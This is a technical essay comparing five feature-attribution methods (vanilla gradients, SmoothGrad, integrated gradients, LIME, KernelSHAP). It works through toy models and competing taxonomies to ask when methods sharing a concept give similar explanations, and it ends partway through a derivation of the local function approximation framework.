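# Do feature-attribution methods that share an underlying concept produce structurally similar explanations?

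## Five attribution methods and the question of whether they resemble each other

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed. For example, a bank's model might estimate an applicant's risk of default from their salary, credit score and past bankruptcies. A feature-attribution method would score each of these three features for that applicant. Researchers have published dozens of such methods, and two methods often give different scores for the same model and applicant. These differences may be haphazard, or they may reflect the ideas behind the methods, so that methods based on the same concept produce explanations with a similar structure.

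Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Because 24 of them thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

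Agreement between two methods is harder to interpret than disagreement, which at least warns a user to be careful. If two methods both rank bankruptcies first, the model may rely on bankruptcies so heavily that any sensible method would detect it, or the methods may carry out nearly the same computation and would have agreed about almost any model. A user who cannot tell these cases apart does not know whether the second method added any evidence. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share their mathematical choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Taken strictly, this principle leaves little room for informative disagreement, since two methods that share every choice have hardly anything left to disagree about. But it does identify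 the difficulty, which is to separate what comes from the model from what comes from the method.

### Model, gradient and baseline

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number $f(x)$, the prediction. In a classifier, the prediction is usually the score of one class, such as "gazelle". Each entry $x_i$ is a feature: a salary, the brightness of a pixel, the count of a word. A feature attribution is a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one number per feature, and an explanation is the list that one method gives for one prediction of one model. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) add an ideal that many methods are designed to meet: the numbers in $\phi$, together with a constant, should sum to the prediction. Some methods are not designed to meet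 it.

The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the prediction changes when feature $i$ changes very slightly and all other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates. For a neural network, backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass.

A feature's contribution to a prediction is measured against a reference input, whereas a derivative depends only on how the model behaves close to the input itself. For example, saying how much a salary of 40,000 added to a prediction means comparing it with another salary or with no salary. The reference input is called the baseline, $x'$, and stands for "feature absent". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) liken this to how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the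 cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image models and a vector of zeros for text. For a table of customer data, the usual choices are zeros or the average of each feature.

### Three methods that use derivatives

Vanilla gradients, the oldest and cheapest of the five methods, takes the gradient itself as the explanation:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The case for it starts from a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and that the weights of this function are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Large derivatives mark the pixels that need to change least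 to affect the score most. For their pictures, they took the largest absolute value over the colour channels, which removes the signs. The formula above keeps the signs, which matters when comparing explanations as lists of numbers.

SmoothGrad averages such gradients over noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

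SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, computes the gradient, repeats this $n$ times and takes the mean. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *SmoothGrad* because gradient maps of images look speckled. They conjectured that much of the speckle is meaningless, because networks consist largely of units with a kink in their response, so the derivative can jump between neighbouring points. In one demonstration, they moved from an image to a copy that no human could tell from it, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed markedly along the way. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples changed little. They judged this by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. The same paper nicknamed the plain gradient "vanilla". Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with an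 absolute value inside the average, which yields different numbers, so results under the same name may not be comparable.

Both methods look only at the input and its close surroundings, and that has a known cost. Sundararajan and colleagues give a model with one feature whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is the sole reason why the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects derivatives along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

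$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average derivative is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature's score is their product, 1. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral, and each point requires one gradient computation.

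The straight line is one choice of path, and other paths between the same two points would divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight path satisfies their axioms. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims as originally stated, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods.

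Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a feature at its baseline value scores zero, however the model uses it. Smilkov and colleagues describe this effect for maps that multiply gradients by pixel values. If zero encodes black, such a map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

### Two methods that switch features off

LIME and KernelSHAP need no derivatives. They feed altered inputs to the model and fit a simple formula to the outputs. A mask $z$, a list of ones and zeros, determines each alteration. Feature $i$ keeps its value if $z_i = 1$ and takes its baseline value if $z_i = 0$. The resulting input is $h(z)$. In a text, a zero deletes a word. In an image, each entry of $z$ usually controls a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and a zero greys out the patch.

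Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without access to its interior. The procedure draws some thousands of random masks, runs the model on each altered input, and weights each mask by its closeness to the original input. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\,\phi}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(h(z)) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i}\phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

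The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the explanation. The weight is $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the altered input and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as $D$ grows. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features with a nonzero score at some $K$ to keep the explanation understandable. A LIME user therefore chooses how to switch features off, the distance measure $D$, the width $\sigma$ and the cap $K$, and each choice can change the scores.

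KernelSHAP solves the same regression with weights that come from game theory. Behind it stands the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Let the features arrive one at a time in random order, starting from the baseline. Each arrival changes the model's output by some amount, and that amount depends on who is already there. The Shapley value of a feature is the change at its arrival, averaged over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are switched on, then

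$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. The scores sum to the prediction minus the output at the baseline, as they do for integrated gradients. The trouble is the cost. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets, more than a million for 20 features.

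Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a regression can find these values. One drops the penalty $\Omega$ and gives a mask with $|z|$ features switched on the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the mask with every feature on and for the mask with every feature off, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the input and at the baseline. If the formula is fitted to all masks, its coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP approximates these values from a sample of masks. With ten features, a mask with one or nine features on has a weight of 1/10, while a mask with five on has a weight of 1/700. LIME's weights instead fall as more features go off. KernelSHAP can also represent absence with more than a single baseline input, since Lundberg and Lee define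 the output without a feature as an average over the values that the feature might have taken.

### A linear model with two rankings

All five methods are easy to work out by hand for the model $f = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at the input $(1, 10)$, with a baseline of zeros. The prediction is 7.

The partial derivatives are 2 and 0.5 everywhere. Vanilla gradients returns (2, 0.5), and SmoothGrad returns the same, because the average of a constant is that constant. Integrated gradients multiplies the same derivatives by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 10, and returns (2, 5). The two masking methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, use four masks. The output is 0 with both features off, 2 with only $x_1$ on, 5 with only $x_2$ on, and 7 with both on. The formula $2z_1 + 5z_2$ fits all four outputs exactly, so the weights on the masks don't affect the fit, and both KernelSHAP and LIME without its penalty return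 (2, 5). Adding the features one at a time gives the same values, since $x_1$ adds 2 and $x_2$ adds 5 in either order.

So two of the methods rank $x_1$ as the more important feature, and three rank $x_2$ higher. Neither an opaque network nor sampling error explains the disagreement, since the whole model fits on one line. Both rankings are correct, because (2, 0.5) measures sensitivity, or how fast the output changes with each feature, while (2, 5) measures contribution, or how much of the output of 7 comes from each feature.

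The example has precedents. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, state it in general form: on a linear model with weights $w$, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad recover $w$, while integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP recover each weight times its feature value. They confirmed the split on a linear regression of life expectancy, with explanations for 100 test points. Earlier, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagined two investments, one of 100,000 dollars that grows by a factor of 1.05 in ten years and one of 1,000 dollars that grows tenfold. An investor with a further dollar to place should look at the growth factors, which favour the small investment. An investor who wonders where the final 115,000 came from should look at the products, 105,000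 and 10,000, which favour the large one. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, a slip that its own total exposes.)

A feature's contribution depends on the baseline, so changing the baseline can also flip the ranking. Suppose the features average 0 and 8 over the bank's customers, and we use these averages as the baseline instead of zeros. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP now return (2, 1), which puts $x_1$ back on top even though the model and the input are unchanged. These scores agree with Lundberg and Lee's result that, on a linear model with independent features, each score is the weight times the feature's difference from its average. Koenen and Wright saw the same shift in a small neural network trained on simulated data. One feature averaged 2 and added its own value to the outcome, and its gradient was close to 1 for every case. Its integrated gradients scores centred on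 about 2 with a zero baseline and moved down towards 0 with the averages as the baseline.

LIME's place in the example also depends on the use of on/off masks. The standard LIME software for tabular data instead draws new values for each feature and records whether they fall into the same range as the original value. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived LIME's coefficients for linear functions and found them proportional to the gradient, but warned that badly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features altogether. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default implementation and again finds scores proportional to the coefficients of a linear function. LIME's scores may therefore follow either the weights or the weights times the values, depending on the implementation.

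A linear model also hides differences between methods, because many different computations give the same result on it. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. The table compares all five methods on both models. The results for the second model use SmoothGrad noise with a standard deviation of 1, and LIME weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for masks with no, one and two features off.

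| Method | $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at (1, 10) | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | (2, 0.5) | (0.92, 0.08) |
| Integrated gradients | (2, 5) | (1, 0) |
| LIME, on/off masks, no penalty | (2, 5) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| KernelSHAP | (2, 5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Near the input, and all along the straight line to the baseline, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ and alone determines the output. Integrated gradients and vanilla gradients therefore give it all the credit. SmoothGrad gives it nearly all, because the noise occasionally pushes $x_1$ above $x_2$. The methods that use masks split the credit equally, because setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so the two features are interchangeable. LIME's scores sum to 1.33 although the output rises by only 1, because its weights don't force the fit to be exact at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues,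 who proposed integrated gradients, conceded that a preference between it and the Shapley division is somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients matches a different method in each column. On the linear model it matches KernelSHAP, which also uses a baseline and aims to divide up the output. On the minimum it matches vanilla gradients, which also uses derivatives. On images, too, a method based on masks can resemble one based on derivatives. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, LIME's scores resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

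### Three questions in one

Whether related methods give similar explanations is thus several questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

One question is whether a single method leaves a recognisable structure on its explanations that persists when the input and the model change. If so, someone who knew neither the model nor the input could identify the method from a batch of its explanations. The toy models are not enough to settle this, since vanilla gradients and integrated gradients return different lists on one of them and identical lists on the other.

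Another question is whether pairs or groups of methods with a common theory resemble each other more than methods without one. Answering it requires a criterion for "common theory", and the literature offers competing ones. Krishna and colleagues sort methods by whether they use gradients or perturbations, Koenen and Wright sort them by the quantity each is meant to measure, and Han and colleagues treat all five as versions of a single procedure. It also requires a measure of resemblance. For example, the explanations (2, 5) and (0.1, 9) are the same if we compare the order of the features, but different if we compare the distance between the numbers.

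The last question is about evidence. A researcher can use a clustering algorithm to sort explanations from many methods into groups, or plot them as points on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. Clustering algorithms return groups for almost any data, including data without real groups. If LIME and KernelSHAP fall in the same cluster, the cause could be the regression they share, but it could also be a common baseline, a common scale or an unusually simple model. Under what conditions would such a cluster show that the shared regression shaped the explanations?

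## What it means for two methods to share a concept

Integrated gradients computes derivatives, like vanilla gradients, and divides up a change in the output, like KernelSHAP. Whether it is more similar to vanilla gradients or KernelSHAP depends on what "sharing a concept" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings in the literature. Two methods may share a way of computing scores, a quantity that the scores measure, a set of design choices, or a rule for dividing the joint effect of several features among them. These meanings group the five methods differently, so the claim that related methods give similar explanations can be true under one meaning and false under another.

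### Computation

The most familiar way to group methods is by how they compute attributions. Gradient-based methods use derivatives (vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients), while perturbation-based methods alter the input (LIME and KernelSHAP). Krishna and colleagues grouped methods this way. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) did too in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, but added a class for methods that pass scores backwards through a network layer by layer.

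The division is useful to someone choosing software, because only the perturbation-based methods work on decision trees. It is much less informative about the scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, describe such classes as "loose collections of approaches that seldom share a precise mechanism". They also treat a derivative as the effect of an infinitesimally small perturbation.

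In practice, it is easy to turn a gradient-based method into a perturbation-based one. On a smooth model, one can approximate vanilla gradients by raising each feature by 0.001 and dividing the change in the output by 0.001. SmoothGrad already combines the two techniques, because it adds noise to the input and then differentiates. With Gaussian noise, it can be computed without differentiation, since the average of $f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon_i/\sigma^2$ over many draws converges to the same score. The same explanation would then count as gradient-based or perturbation-based depending on which formula the programmer used.

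### Explanation target

Koenen and Wright sort methods for neural networks by what the scores measure, and arrive at four groups.

*Prediction-sensitive* methods use plain gradients and so measure sensitivity. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad belong here.

*Fixed-reference* methods are designed to split the prediction $f(x)$ into one part per feature, each measured against a reference built into the method, usually zero. The simplest is gradient × input, which multiplies the derivative with respect to each feature by that feature's value.

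*Reference-based* methods let the user choose the reference $x'$ and divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the input features. Examples are integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at the reference.

*Shapley-based* methods divide the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, among the features. Koenen and Wright's examples are DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which average the results of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, respectively, over many reference inputs.

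The scheme covers only methods made for neural networks, so it does not classify LIME or KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP fits the definition of the Shapley-based group when it represents absent features by an average over the data. LIME is harder to classify because its scores on a linear model depend on the implementation. It could count as prediction-sensitive in one software package and reference-based in another.

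The four groups have two targets between them. The first group measures sensitivity, and the other three measure contribution to a change in the output. Those three differ in a setting, the starting point of the change, which can be built in, chosen by the user, or averaged over the data. Integrated gradients with one baseline is reference-based, but averaged over a hundred baselines from the data it becomes expected gradients, which belongs to the Shapley-based group. Conversely, KernelSHAP with a single baseline of zeros divides $f(x) - f(0)$ among the features, which is the target of the reference-based group. Consistent with this, the two groups behaved much alike in Koenen and Wright's simulations when the reference was the feature averages.

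### Removal strategy and summary technique

A longer paper by the same team that criticised the loose classes replaces them with explicit design choices. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analyse 26 methods that score features by taking groups of them away from the model. Three choices define each method:

- the removal strategy, which is the rule for simulating the absence of a feature;
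- the model behaviour, which is the quantity under observation while features disappear, such as the prediction or the model's error;
- the summary technique, which turns the results of many removals into one score per feature.

A method can combine any removal strategy with any model behaviour and any summary technique. LIME and KernelSHAP share a model behaviour, the prediction, but use different removal strategies and summary techniques.

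By default, KernelSHAP removes a feature by averaging over values from other cases in the data, while LIME for images uses a single default value. LIME for tables draws a replacement that must differ from the original. To remove a salary of 40,000, for example, it draws a salary from another bracket. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value.

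The removal strategy can change the explanation even when everything else is the same. Suppose a model simply returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Both features average 0, and we explain the input (1, 1). If we fill in an absent $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, as KernelSHAP does, the Shapley values are (1, 0), since the model never uses $x_2$. If we instead fill in $x_1$ with the values that usually accompany $x_2 = 1$, then knowing either feature is enough to predict an output of 1, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). Both computations use the Shapley value as their summary, and both are called SHAP in the literature. Lundberg and Lee's definition allows for the second, conditional version, while the standard software uses the first.

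KernelSHAP's summary technique is the Shapley value, and LIME's is an additive formula. The same kind of regression produces both, so the two techniques are more alike than they sound.

The 26 methods do not include vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, none of which removes whole features in groups. Integrated gradients comes closest, but it moves all features towards the baseline together. So the criterion that draws the finest distinction between LIME and KernelSHAP cannot be used to compare either of them with these three methods.

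### Dividing joint effects

Deng and colleagues cover part of this gap by starting from the model. A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a constant times powers of the features' distances from the baseline:

$$c\,(x_1-x'_1)^{\kappa_1}(x_2-x'_2)^{\kappa_2}\cdots(x_d-x'_d)^{\kappa_d}$$

The exponent $\kappa_i$ is zero if feature $i$ plays no part in the term. Some terms contain only one feature. For feature $j$, the sum of these is its independent effect, $\psi(j)$. Other terms contain several features, and the sum of all terms that contain exactly the features in a set $S$ is the interaction effect $J(S)$. Together they make up the whole change in the output:

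$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_j \psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} J(S)$$

Deng and colleagues then write the score of feature $i$ as a weighted sum of these effects:

$$\phi_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

Here $w_{i,j}$ is the share of feature $j$'s independent effect that goes to feature $i$, and $w_{i,S}$ is the share of the interaction within $S$ that goes to feature $i$. On this account, methods are related if they use similar weights.

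Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room from three objects, each present (1) or absent (0):

$$f = 3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$$

With the book, desk and lamp all present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2. The Shapley value assigns the independent effect to the book and splits the interaction effect equally, so the book scores 3.67 and the desk and lamp score 0.67 each. Occlusion removes one object at a time and records the drop in output, so the book scores 5 and the desk and lamp score 2 each. The occlusion scores add up to 9 instead of 5 because they count the interaction effect three times.

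Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are closely related because both attribute each independent effect entirely to its own feature and divide each interaction in full among only the features that take part in it. The Shapley value gives each participating feature an equal share, $1/|S|$, while integrated gradients splits each term of the expansion in proportion to the exponents, so feature $i$ receives $\kappa_i / \sum_j \kappa_j$. In the study room example, every exponent is 1, so the two methods agree.

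The scheme's fourteen methods do not include vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. They do include gradient × input, but its place depends on replacing the model with a linear function that has the same slopes at the input. Deng and colleagues conclude that gradient × input reflects only independent effects. This is true of the linear function but not of the model itself. In the study room example, the model's derivative with respect to the book is $3 + 2 = 5$, which includes the whole interaction.

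A Taylor expansion also requires a smooth function, and many networks have kinks, so Deng and colleagues analyze smoothed versions of them. They checked their formulas on a small smooth network that classifies handwritten digits, using only first- and second-order terms. The predicted scores differed from the actual ones by 0.82% for integrated gradients and 1.18% for the Shapley value. The baseline was the input plus random noise. A black image would have been a harder test, since a short expansion is most accurate over short distances.

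### The five methods side by side

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey, the most recent attempt to place all these methods in one framework, compares them by five choices. The value function defines the output when only some features are present, so it corresponds to the removal strategy. The reference is the baseline, and the path is the route from the baseline to the input. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as local. The conservation rule governs how a fixed total passes backwards through the layers of a network, and none of our five methods uses it.

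Sarpong and Commey claim that every method of this kind depends on at least one of the five choices. The vanilla gradients method seems to be an exception, unless a neighbourhood shrunk to a single point counts as a perturbation distribution.

| Method | Computation | Explanation target | Removal; summary | Split of interactions | 2026 family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | Gradient | Prediction-sensitive | Not covered | Not covered | Gradient and backpropagation |
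| SmoothGrad | Gradient | Prediction-sensitive | Not covered | Not covered | Gradient and backpropagation |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | Reference-based | Not covered | By exponent | Path |
| LIME | Perturbation | Not covered | Default value or replacement draw; additive formula | Not covered | Perturbation |
| KernelSHAP | Perturbation | Shapley-based, by extension | Average over data; Shapley value | Equal shares | Shapley |

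Only vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad are grouped together in every column. LIME and KernelSHAP are in the same family when methods are grouped by computation, but not in the 2026 taxonomy. That separation is partly a matter of terminology, because Sarpong and Commey themselves describe KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME and call LIME's rule for removing features a direct counterpart of the value function in Shapley methods. Because some cells are blank, a researcher who wants to compare all five methods by removal strategy or by the split of interactions first has to extend the scheme using their own judgement.

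### Integrated gradients between two families

Integrated gradients has the most contested place in the table. It belongs with vanilla gradients by computation, since it averages them along a line, but with KernelSHAP by target. Its origins support the grouping with KernelSHAP. Sarpong and Commey point out that its formula is exactly the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value that economists use to share costs. The Shapley value adds whole features one after another, while the Aumann–Shapley value divides every feature into tiny portions and adds them evenly mixed. At any moment the same fraction of every feature has been added, so the model's input lies on the straight line between the baseline and $x$.

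The model $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, shows what each side of the family contributes:

- Vanilla gradients returns (2, 1).
- Integrated gradients returns (0.67, 0.33).
- KernelSHAP returns (0.5, 0.5).

Integrated gradients scores add up to the output of 1, like KernelSHAP scores and unlike vanilla gradient scores. But the integrated gradients scores are in a ratio of two to one, as in vanilla gradients. So whether integrated gradients is more similar to KernelSHAP or to vanilla gradients depends on whether we compare totals or proportions.

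The proportions differ because KernelSHAP evaluates the model only with each feature fully on or fully off. Since $1^2 = 1$ and $0^2 = 0$, $x_1^2 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ are equal at all of those inputs, so KernelSHAP gives them the same attributions. The same is true of LIME with on/off masks, which also scores the two features equally. Integrated gradients also uses the values in between, where the two expressions differ. If we replace the model with the polynomial that matches it at every on/off input and has no exponent above 1 (called Owen's multilinear extension in game theory), integrated gradients on that polynomial returns the Shapley values of the original model.

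Integrated gradients also shares more formal properties with KernelSHAP than with vanilla gradients. Sarpong and Commey list nine properties, such as completeness and a score of zero for any feature that the model ignores. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP both satisfy six of them without conditions, while integrated gradients and vanilla gradients share only three. That second count should probably be four, because Sarpong and Commey do not credit vanilla gradients with symmetry. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the model. Vanilla gradients satisfies this because the derivatives with respect to two such features are always equal.

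Whether a shared target or a shared computation better predicts similarity depends on how similarity is measured. A shared target seems the better guide to whether scores have the same scale and total, and therefore to how their sizes compare. On models with strong curvature, a shared computation may be the better guide to their proportions.

### Can a framework that covers everything predict anything?

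One might object that these frameworks are too broad to be useful. If a framework includes every method, we cannot use two methods' shared membership to judge whether their explanations are similar.

Two methods can fit the same framework without having much in common, because some frameworks fit almost any method. Sarpong and Commey describe the formula $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, with one on/off variable $z_i$ per feature, as the common language of LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. But any list of scores fits that formula, including a list of random numbers. Deng and colleagues' weighted sum is almost as permissive if the weights can be chosen after seeing the scores. Han and colleagues' proposal to treat all five methods as versions of one procedure has the same problem. Covert and colleagues' grid has so many empty combinations that they could build more than 60 new methods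 by filling some of them in.

Even a single method can be too wide. Covert and colleagues showed that LIME's regression, without its penalty, reproduces several other summary techniques if one changes the weights on the masks. Applied to the study room, with scores in the order book, desk, lamp, it gives:

| Masks that receive weight | Resulting summary technique | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Those with at most one object present | Add each object alone | (3, 0, 0) |
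| All, equally | Banzhaf value, an unweighted average over all sets | (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| All, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley value | (3.67, 0.67, 0.67) |
| Those with at most one object absent | Remove each object alone | (5, 2, 2) |

The desk's score ranges from 0 to 2, even though the model, input, removal strategy and regression are the same in every row. Sharing a weighted linear regression is therefore a weak reason to expect two methods' explanations to match.

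The framework answers this objection because its parameters yield predictions. Deng and colleagues fix the weights of integrated gradients and the Shapley value before anyone looks at a score, and the predictions that follow from those weights could turn out to be false. If the two methods use the same single baseline, they must agree exactly on any smooth model without interactions, however curved it is. They must also agree when all the features in each interaction term have the same exponent. On $x_1^2 x_2$ they must differ by one sixth for each feature. A gap between them on a model without interactions would have to come from a difference in the baseline or an error in the approximation.

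The same reasoning can show that a seemingly fundamental choice does not matter for a given model. Sarpong and Commey use the model $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both return (0.5, 0.5). With a baseline of (1, 0), both return (0, 1), because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Grouping these four explanations by similarity would therefore separate them by baseline rather than by method.

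This also limits the frameworks' usefulness. Sarpong and Commey represent each method as a point in a space of choices and advise users to find the neighbourhood that matches their question. But the space has no distances, so it can't show whether changing the path moves a method further than changing the baseline, and the examples above show that the answer depends on the model. Counting shared choices therefore can't replace measuring similarity, and the count is undefined for pairs such as vanilla gradients and KernelSHAP, because vanilla gradients has no baseline.

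A testable claim that two methods share a concept has to specify which choices they share, which choice they differ on, and for what kind of model that difference should or should not affect the explanations. Suppose LIME and KernelSHAP fall in the same cluster. If they stay together when one of them switches to another baseline, their shared use of regression could still explain the similarity. If they separate, the similarity depended on using the same baseline.

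## When shared theory makes two methods give the same answer

For some pairs of methods, a proof establishes in advance whether their explanations will agree. Each proof holds only under certain conditions, which may concern the model, the settings or the number of samples. Han and colleagues give the broadest collection of these proofs, deriving eight methods from a single problem they call local function approximation.

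### One problem, eight methods

Local function approximation generalises the idea behind LIME. A simple function $g$ stands in for the model $f$ near the input $x$, and the coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. To define "near", Han and colleagues draw a random quantity $\xi$ from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ and combine it with $x$, by addition or multiplication, into an altered input $x_\xi$. The explanation is the simple function with the smallest average loss over these altered inputs:

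$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple functions, which for all eight methods consists of the linear functions $g(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, so the weights $w$ are the attribution. The loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ at one altered input. Han and colleagues require a valid loss to average zero exactly when $f(x_\xi) = g(x_\xi)$ for every altered input.

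Two losses are enough for the eight methods. Squared error compares the outputs of the two functions. Gradient matching compares their derivatives with respect to $\xi$:

$$\ell_{gm} = \bigl\| \nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g(x_\xi) \bigr\|^2$$

Two functions with the same gradient can still differ by a constant, so gradient matching determines the weights but not the intercept.

| Method | Altered input | Distribution of $\xi$ | Loss |
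|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x + \xi$ | Gaussian, standard deviation $\sigma$ | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | $x + \xi$ | Gaussian, standard deviation $\sigma$ | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla gradients | $x + \xi$ | Gaussian, $\sigma \to 0$ | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | $\xi x$ | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | $\xi x$ | Uniform from $a$ to 1, $a \to 1$ | Gradient matching |
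| LIME | $x$ with some features at zero | Masks, exponential weights | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | $x$ with some features at zero | Masks, Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | $x$ with some features at zero | Masks with a single one | Squared error |

C-LIME, or continuous LIME, is a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of masking it, then fits an ordinary linear regression.

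The framework excludes DeepLIFT and other methods that modify backpropagation, because they can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function and so can't be approximations of that function. It also excludes gradients without their signs, because they can never recover a negative weight.

### Why the solutions are the familiar formulas

Theorem 1 of the framework covers the methods that use gradient matching. For SmoothGrad, the gradient of $g$ is the same list $w$ everywhere, so the average loss is the mean squared distance between $w$ and the model's gradients at the noisy inputs. The average of a set of lists minimises the mean squared distance to them, so the best $w$ is the average of these gradients, which is SmoothGrad. This equality is exact for a given set of noise samples. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the noisy inputs move towards $x$ and the solution tends to the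 gradient at $x$, which is vanilla gradients.

For integrated gradients, the altered inputs lie on the line between a baseline of zeros and $x$. By the chain rule, the derivative of $f(\xi x)$ with respect to the $i$-th multiplier is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. If the gradient of $g$ is again $w$, the best $w_i$ is the average of this quantity along the line:

$$w_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

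This is the usual formula with a baseline of zero. For any other baseline $x'$, the altered input is $x' + \xi(x - x')$, so the factor $x_i$ becomes $x_i - x'_i$.

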